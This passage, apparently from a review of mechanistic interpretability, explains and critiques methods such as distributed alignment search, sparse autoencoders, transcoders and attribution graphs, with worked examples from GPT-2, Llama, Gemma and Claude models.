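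Their example is h₃ in the tiny network, the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. It splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5 as before, swapping along the connected part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the faithful direction seems to fail the test.

However, the formula for a swap assumes a direction of length 1, while the calculation uses the connected part at its own length of about 0.45. Rescaling the connected part to length 1 restores the output of 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because every connected part in this network points along (0, 2, 1). The tiny network therefore cannot show whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones, so the results from GPT-2 matter more.

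Wu and colleagues object to measuring the effect by the relative fall in logit difference. After swaps along the MLP direction, the model gave the predicted name only about 4% of the time, compared with about 70% for the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. A large relative fall in the logit difference can indeed mean little. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model's answer stays the same.

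However, their own experiments give a reason not to dismiss small effects, because a part can contribute to a signal without being able to change the answer alone. No single head in layer 8 achieved more than about 0%, while the layer's combined attention output reached 48%. Leaving out the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 lowered that figure the most.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. Such a direction only has to make the model output "Rome", so it may not represent location. This objection does not apply to the name task, where the test prompts used new names and sentence templates.

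Part of the disagreement is about the unit of analysis. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the tiny network's hidden values can make the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They also concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely. Calling the direction illusory requires assuming that the MLP is a meaningful part of the model. Their tests are useful in practice whether or not the direction is called illusory. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

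### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts do not fit on a single line. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, which Lee and colleagues count as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Idealised, day k has the coordinates

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

With k = 0 for Monday, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The two days have the same first coordinate, so a researcher also needs the second to tell them apart.

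No fixed steering vector can shift every day by two days either, because the operation is a rotation by about 103 degrees. Moving from Monday to Wednesday changes the coordinates by (−1.22, 0.97), while moving from Thursday to Saturday changes them by (0.68, −1.41). Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday also passes close to the centre of the circle, where no day is represented. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that following the curve instead shifts the model's predictions smoothly from the starting point to the target.

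The circle is a counterexample to the claim that every concept has one direction, but it lies in a plane, so a linear probe with two outputs can read it and a researcher can swap the activations' components in that plane between runs. Other shapes include a spiral for numbers in addition problems, found in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A single direction may still be good enough in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering often works even when a concept is only partly linear.

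### Binding words to their roles

Another problem with adding up one direction per concept is that addition ignores order. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 3). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (3, 4).

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that models combine each word, called a filler, with a vector for its role. The combination is a tensor product, a grid containing every product of one number from the filler and one from the role. The whole representation is

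h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

If the role vectors are (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). "Dogs chase cats" gives the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the two sentences now have different grids.

The researchers trained a model with this structure to imitate a network's activations, then inserted the imitations into the original network. This changed the networks' behaviour little, both in small networks and in seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 14B. They could also edit a word's role. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

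Simple directions could represent every combination of word and role if each combination had its own direction, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 50,000 words and ten roles, this would take 500,000 directions. It also wouldn't explain why the imitation worked for new combinations, for example when "scientist" had never been a subject in its training sentences.

In the role–filler account, moving a word f from subject to object means adding W(f ⊗ (r_object − r_subject)). This vector differs for each word, so a search for a single "make it the object" direction would fail. The account is still linear in the filler and the role separately, because W and the role vector together turn any filler into a vector to add. The successful imitations show that this structure is enough to reproduce the behaviour, and the edits are stronger evidence that the models rely on it.

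### What the researcher must know in advance

Directions can reveal computations that no individual neuron performs. One test of DAS used a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. DAS found subspaces where swapping activations between inputs produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, so the network computed the intermediate comparisons exactly, but across many neurons. In both tasks of the original study, the learned subspaces did at least as well as the best match to individual neurons.

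The drawback is that the researcher has to know what to look for. Mueller and colleagues note that finding a subspace usually requires a specific hypothesis, labelled data that isolates the concept, or enough computing power to group existing units automatically. A poor choice of labels can hide a representation. Probes of a model trained on the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy when researchers labelled the pieces black or white, which could have suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board. Accuracy rose to 99% when they labelled the pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

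A set of successful directions is also not a complete list of the concepts a model represents. Probes for truth, gender and language do not reveal a fourth concept that nobody thought to label, even if it influences the output more than the other three.

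## Features learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations alone, without the labels a probe needs. Researchers then work out what each direction responds to.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in a model, such as an MLP or the residual stream, and computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

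x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder, on the first line, turns x into a long list f of feature strengths. The decoder, on the second, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_d) by its strength and adds up the results. The vectors b_e and b_d are learned constants. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, makes active features costly, and λ sets how costly. Simply counting the active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that a count gives training nothing to follow, because it stays the same under almost any small change in the strengths. The procedure is:

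1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and store its activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer transformer.
2. Encode and decode a batch of vectors, compute the loss, and adjust the SAE's weights to reduce it.
3. Keep every feature direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.
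4. From time to time, look for dead features, which no longer activate on any input. Reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE rebuilds badly.

Dictionaries for the same activations can differ greatly in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose an activation consists of one feature at strength 5. If the SAE assigns it strength f, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the SAE's value is 4.5. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on strength. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged.

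### Concepts found without labels

The 2023 dictionaries contained features for DNA sequences and legal language, as well as the Arabic script feature described earlier. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

A year later, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) summarises the results. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many responded to their concept in several languages and in images. Templeton and colleagues believed that a complete set of features would be orders of magnitude larger.

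The features also worked for steering. When Templeton and colleagues held a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation, the model's advice for getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Because the feature had never been observed at that strength, such a test shows what the direction can do, which may differ from what it does normally.

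Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce both findings in Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs. They found interpretable features and could steer with them, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place but not how an MLP turns its input into its output. A typical SAE feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a connection between two features on one prompt may not hold on the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided the problem by replacing the MLP with a wider, sparser one:

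z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Here x is the MLP's input. The only difference from an SAE's loss is the target, which is now the MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of a feature j in a later layer is

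contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength zᵢ depends on the prompt, but the dot product is the same on every prompt. If it is 0.5, feature i contributes 1.5 whenever its strength is 3. (Paths through attention heads need a longer formula.)

Researchers can use the same fixed weights to guess what a feature detects without looking at any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of its encoder vector with every token's input vector. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames.

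They also compared 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, so the extra information about the computation did not make the features harder to understand.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Similar features often activate one another in layer after layer, which makes circuits long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened them with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The rebuilt MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

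ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths at the first three layers and each W is a separate decoder matrix.

Replacing all the MLPs with these outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, a CLT with 10 million features had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The errors compound from layer to layer. The test was also fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

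To study one prompt, they make the replacement model match the original exactly:

- At each layer and token position, they add an error term, the real MLP output minus the CLT's version of it.
- They freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run.
- They also freeze the numbers that normalisation divides by.

The match is no evidence that the features are right, since a random dictionary with its errors added back would match too. The purpose of freezing is to make the interactions between features linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. An attribution graph displays these contributions as arrows:

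arrow from s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows between them, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes and arrows. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand.

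In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, several paths combine to produce 95. One path handles the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, using features such as those for sums around 92.

### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention patterns hides why a model attended to a token. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but omits the induction step, in which the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

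*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for each pair of features. With 100 active features at each of two positions, each head's score has 10,000 terms.

Error terms are a different kind of gap, because they influence later features but nothing in the graph explains them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on those tokens were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. If a model answers a question because features for a familiar name have switched off its "can't answer" features, the default graph leaves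 out the features that were switched off.

### Feature splitting

When a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Splitting lowers the loss because a specialised direction fits its examples more closely and only one of the two features has to be active at a time.

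Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a probe on the best single feature for a concept and then on the best two. They count a split if the second feature raises the probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03. The score rose clearly for "starts with L".

Feature splitting does no harm if a researcher can find all the resulting features, but there can be many. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A researcher looking for a single feature that makes the model say "during" would therefore find only part of the mechanism. Their features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

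### Feature absorption

Absorption leaves unexpected gaps in a general feature. It can occur when one concept always implies another. The word "snake", for example, always starts with S. Suppose the model represents "snake" along the direction n and "starts with S" along s, where n and s have length 1 and are at right angles. At strength 1 each, the activation for "snake" is n + s. An SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

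| | Active features | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "starts with S" (direction s) at 1, "snake" (direction n) at 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption | "snake" (direction (n + s)/√2) at √2 | 1.41λ |

The reconstruction error is zero with or without absorption, but absorption needs fewer active features, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature still activates on other S-words but stays off for "snake". Training a TopK SAE also favours absorption, because it frees one of the k places for another feature.

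Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

A real case occurs in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, where a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the initial S. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short". Ablating it after removing the probe's direction from it had no significant effect.

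Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates it, since it counts only cases where a single feature does the absorbing and the general feature is completely inactive. A researcher who reads only the examples that activate a feature will never see the cases where it should have activated but didn't.

### The unexplained residue

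No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error can be predicted by a linear function of the original activation, so it is not just random noise. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, such a function explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself.

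A missing feature would produce this pattern. If the dictionary has no feature for "French", the error contains the "French" direction whenever French text appears, and a linear function can predict that part of the error from the activation. A larger dictionary could reduce the error by learning the feature.

The remaining error, which no linear function predicts, is more troubling. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, when the average number of active features was held fixed. Larger and smaller SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this part of the error, the features were less interpretable. The error still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it is not harmless noise. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it, which suggests that some of it is structure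 a single-layer SAE cannot capture.

### Dependence on size and random seed

If SAE features were the true units of a model, a larger SAE would keep the features of a smaller one and add those it lacked. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested this by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Others could only replace similar features already in the smaller SAE.

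Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many were combinations of simpler ones, so the features of the larger dictionary are not basic units either. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a feature for Einstein breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Even at a fixed size, the features vary with the random seed used to start training. Barez and colleagues, citing Paulo and Belrose, report that often fewer than 50% of features stay the same when only the seed changes. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary substantially.

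The cause may be that several sparse descriptions fit the same activation. With the directions for "French" (0.6, 0.8) and "plural" (0.8, −0.6) from the earlier example, strength 1 of each gives the point (1.4, 0.2). But strengths of 1.4 and 0.2 along the original axes give the same point, also with two active features. Many more examples can determine which description is sparser overall, but a rare feature appears in few. When one SAE design scores slightly better than another, the difference might also come from the seed.

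### High scores on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features look interpretable even when the language model has learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. Another language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

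In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, in which scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "cat", and the description "the word cat" will predict well when it activates. The score accurately measures how well the description fits, but it isn't evidence that the model learned the feature. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in randomised models mostly still responded to only one or a few.

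Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted SAEs came close to normal ones on four measures:

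| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The SAE with movable directions can learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to the direction of an unrelated concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The SAE's high scores are therefore weaker evidence against the measures than those of an SAE with fully fixed directions.

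Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong.

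### Replies from defenders

One response is to improve the architecture, and the TopK result shows that this can matter a lot. But Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too, and Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction does not reliably improve performance on other tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together, address splitting and absorption more directly. They were among the three designs that did badly on the artificial data, but the features in that data occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy for a Matryoshka SAE to use.

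A more drastic option is to fine-tune the language model together with its SAE while keeping the feature directions nearly perpendicular. Each activation then has a unique description, but that description applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original.

The main defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them on the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features in the addition example, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when by the same logic it should have given 92. Across many pairs of features, the influence that the graph predicted one feature would have on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

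One layer after a change, the direction of the predicted effect had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real one, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. The tests are also coarse because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect and kept attention frozen, which hides any effects that pass through changes in attention.

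These tests are especially important for CLTs, whose training can favour shortcuts. The sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One early feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2 (about 1.41), whereas two features that each write one of those vectors have a total of 2. A CLT may therefore use one early feature where the original model computes a second step from the first. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the CLT's graph had only features from layer 1. The shorter version is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model uses the chain.

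Other defenders accept that dictionaries are not unique. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, and Barez and colleagues recommend describing features as one valid approximation. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be useful if researchers can use each to predict what happens when they change its features. This supports claims about interventions that researchers have tested, but it does not justify claiming that a concept is absent because no feature represents it. Work on the graphs has spread beyond Anthropic. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

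### Predicting which features steer a model

Two features can activate on the same words and have different effects. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two cross-layer transcoder features for "green" that were both active when a Claude model was asked the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing. The second feature mainly influenced later features for colour codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

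To find such differences, they rank a feature's connections by

V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where V is the fixed weight from feature s to a later feature t, aₛ and aₜ are their strengths, and E is an average over ordinary text. The average removes large weights between features that are never active together.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked which feature in each group would steer the answer to a prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is the average for a random one, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature most. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes barely helped (0.446). Adding the downstream connections instead improved the score to 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the score of 0.457 suggests that the usual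 descriptions give little information about what a feature does.

### One set of features for a whole turn

An ordinary SAE produces a separate list of features for every token. If 50 features are active per token, a 300-token reply has 15,000 activations to interpret, many of them about syntax or particular words. In the June 2026 edition, Der, Kamath and Thompson instead average the residual stream over each conversation turn and train an SAE on the averages, which leaves 50 activations for the same reply.

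One comparison of ordinary and turn-averaged SAE features used the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time using the ordinary features and 74% of the time using the turn-averaged ones, which contain fewer specific words. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of the turn in 77% of cases. Averaging can also hide brief events, since a feature with a strength of 10 on a single token adds only 0.02 to the average over a 500-token turn.

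## The same behaviour analysed in different units

Most studies described so far analysed one behaviour in one kind of unit, so their results cannot show which unit explains a behaviour best. A few studies keep the behaviour the same and change only the unit.

### Subject–verb agreement

After "The athlete that the managers like", a verb has to agree with "athlete", so "does" is right and "do" is wrong. Arora and colleagues used prompts like this to compare units in Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each prompt with one in which the subject's number was different ("The athletes that the managers like"). For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find circuits and 40 others to test them. The steps were:

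1. Score each unit by its estimated contribution to the logit difference between the two verb forms. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.
2. Keep the highest-scoring units as the circuit.
3. Replace all other units of that kind with their average activations, and measure faithfulness. Then ablate the circuit itself to measure completeness.
4. Repeat for circuits of different sizes and for other kinds of unit.

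The candidate units were MLP neurons, the coordinates of three vectors (the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs), and the features of SAEs trained on each of those vectors.

Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the output coordinates as "neurons". But an MLP's output has no privileged basis, because the second matrix mixes the neurons together. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). It adds (1, −1, 1, −1) to the output, so a circuit must include either that neuron or all four coordinates to preserve its contribution. The four coordinates also carry the contributions of every other neuron in the layer.

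Moving the measurement to the neurons removed most of the SAEs' advantage, but SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's contribution as

score = (a − a′) × average gradient between a′ and a

where a is the unit's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the altered prompt, and the gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation. They computed the average from ten points, which is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models.

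Their second method, RelP, needs only one gradient calculation. It holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values from the original run, so the rest of the calculation is linear. It also halves the credit wherever the model multiplies two signals. For example, if a gate of 3 multiplies a signal of 2, the result is 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the gate and 2 × 3 = 6 for the signal, a total of 12. After halving, each gets 3, and the total is 6, which matches the result.

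With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were as small as SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on the original model, so these scores do not depend on the linear approximation. They also report supporting results from two Gemma 2 models. The comparison favoured SAEs in one respect, because an SAE circuit could include an error term, which supplies everything the SAE failed to reconstruct at one place in the model. But better SAEs than the public ones they used might still give smaller circuits.

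A list of 200 neurons is much simpler than an account of how they interact. When Arora and colleagues selected connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The neuron circuits also cover only the MLPs, so they don't explain how attention carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

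To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced this question in a Claude model using cross-layer transcoder features. In their account, features for Dallas and for states activate features for Texas, while other features represent the concept of a capital and promote naming one. Both groups activate features that promote the answer "Austin".

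Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens, which left 257. They then selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the Anthropic account:

- Capital: six neurons, including one for Washington, D.C.
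- State: six neurons, including one for statehood.
- Dallas: two neurons, one mainly for Houston and one for various places in Texas.
- Texas: two neurons.
- Say a capital: four neurons, all with "capital" in their descriptions.
- Say Austin: three neurons, including one for words ending in "un".

Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the strength of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

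Finding similar steps in a different model with a different unit makes it less likely that they are an artifact of the transcoder. But the two analyses were not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for and chose neurons whose descriptions fitted. Neither neuron in the Dallas group is specific to Dallas. The diagram also leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and another 12 that the researchers excluded by hand from all their circuits. Some of the 234 may work against the answer or provide another route to it.

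The transcoder account has the gaps described earlier, such as error terms and skipped steps. Neither account explains why the attention heads move information about Texas to the end of the prompt, because both methods hold attention weights fixed.

Arora and colleagues also point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not run the most direct comparison, which would replace the transcoder features with neurons and keep the rest of the tracing method the same. Ameisen and colleagues reported only one neuron baseline, which selected neurons by activation strength.

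### A benchmark for different units

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares units on several tasks and models. One part tests whether a method can find a variable the researcher specifies, such as the digit carried in addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add to 12, so the model should carry a 1, while 30 + 47 has nothing to carry. If the method has found the carry variable, copying its value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

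The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B across layers and kinds of test prompt. DAS learns new directions for each variable from examples of how the answer should change. The next three methods use the same kind of examples, but only to choose from a fixed list of units.

| Units swapped | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
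| Selected coordinates | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 53 | 62 | 37 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole vector | 46 | 53 | 35 |

*MIB* concludes that SAE features are no better than "neurons", but it uses "neuron" to mean any coordinate of a hidden vector. The vectors in these tests came from the residual stream, so the result is weak evidence about the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied. The selected coordinates may do well because a large enough set can approximate a useful subspace. DAS has the advantage of fitting its directions to the variable being tested, so its higher scores do not show that it would be better at discovering variables nobody had specified.

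A low score can also mean that the researcher is looking for the wrong variable. *MIB* suggests that the models may not represent a carried digit, or may represent it nonlinearly. The first possibility fits the addition graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where separate paths compute the last digit and estimate the size of the answer.

For name completion, *MIB* tested the position and token signals in the four S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small. It measured the squared error between the predicted and actual logit differences, so lower is better:

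| Units swapped | Position signal | Token signal |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Selected coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The best assignment of whole heads linked the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal to head 8.10. Units smaller than a head separated the two signals better. This comparison did not include SAE features. The evidence for them on name completion is instead that they helped Kissane and colleagues form a better hypothesis about the position signal, which the team then confirmed without an SAE.

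Another part of *MIB* compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of the connections between them. It measures faithfulness f at many circuit sizes k, where k is the fraction of the model's connections included, and calculates

distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

On name completion in GPT-2 small, a fast attribution method scored 0.38 when circuits were built from whole components and 0.03 when they were built from connections. Lower scores are better, and random circuits score about 0.7. Whole components score worse mainly because including a component brings in all its outgoing connections, whether or not the behaviour depends on them.

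In a later competition based on the benchmark, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the score for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70, though a version tested on the carried digit brought no gain. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible nonlinear function may find a variable that the model does not have.

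### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

This problem has a mathematical basis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation in DAS with any reversible function φ. The researcher applies φ to the activations of two prompts, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and converts them back with φ⁻¹. Sutter and colleagues proved that some φ makes the network match any given algorithm perfectly under five conditions:

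- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The second and third conditions explain why this is possible. Since every prompt has its own activation, φ can work like a lookup table that maps each activation to the value the algorithm would compute for that prompt. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The algorithm is then in the mapping, and the network only has to give different inputs different activations.

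Such a table could be impossible to learn from limited examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear mappings. They used Pythia models and a name-completion algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. The nonlinear mappings reached 100% accuracy on held-out prompts even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

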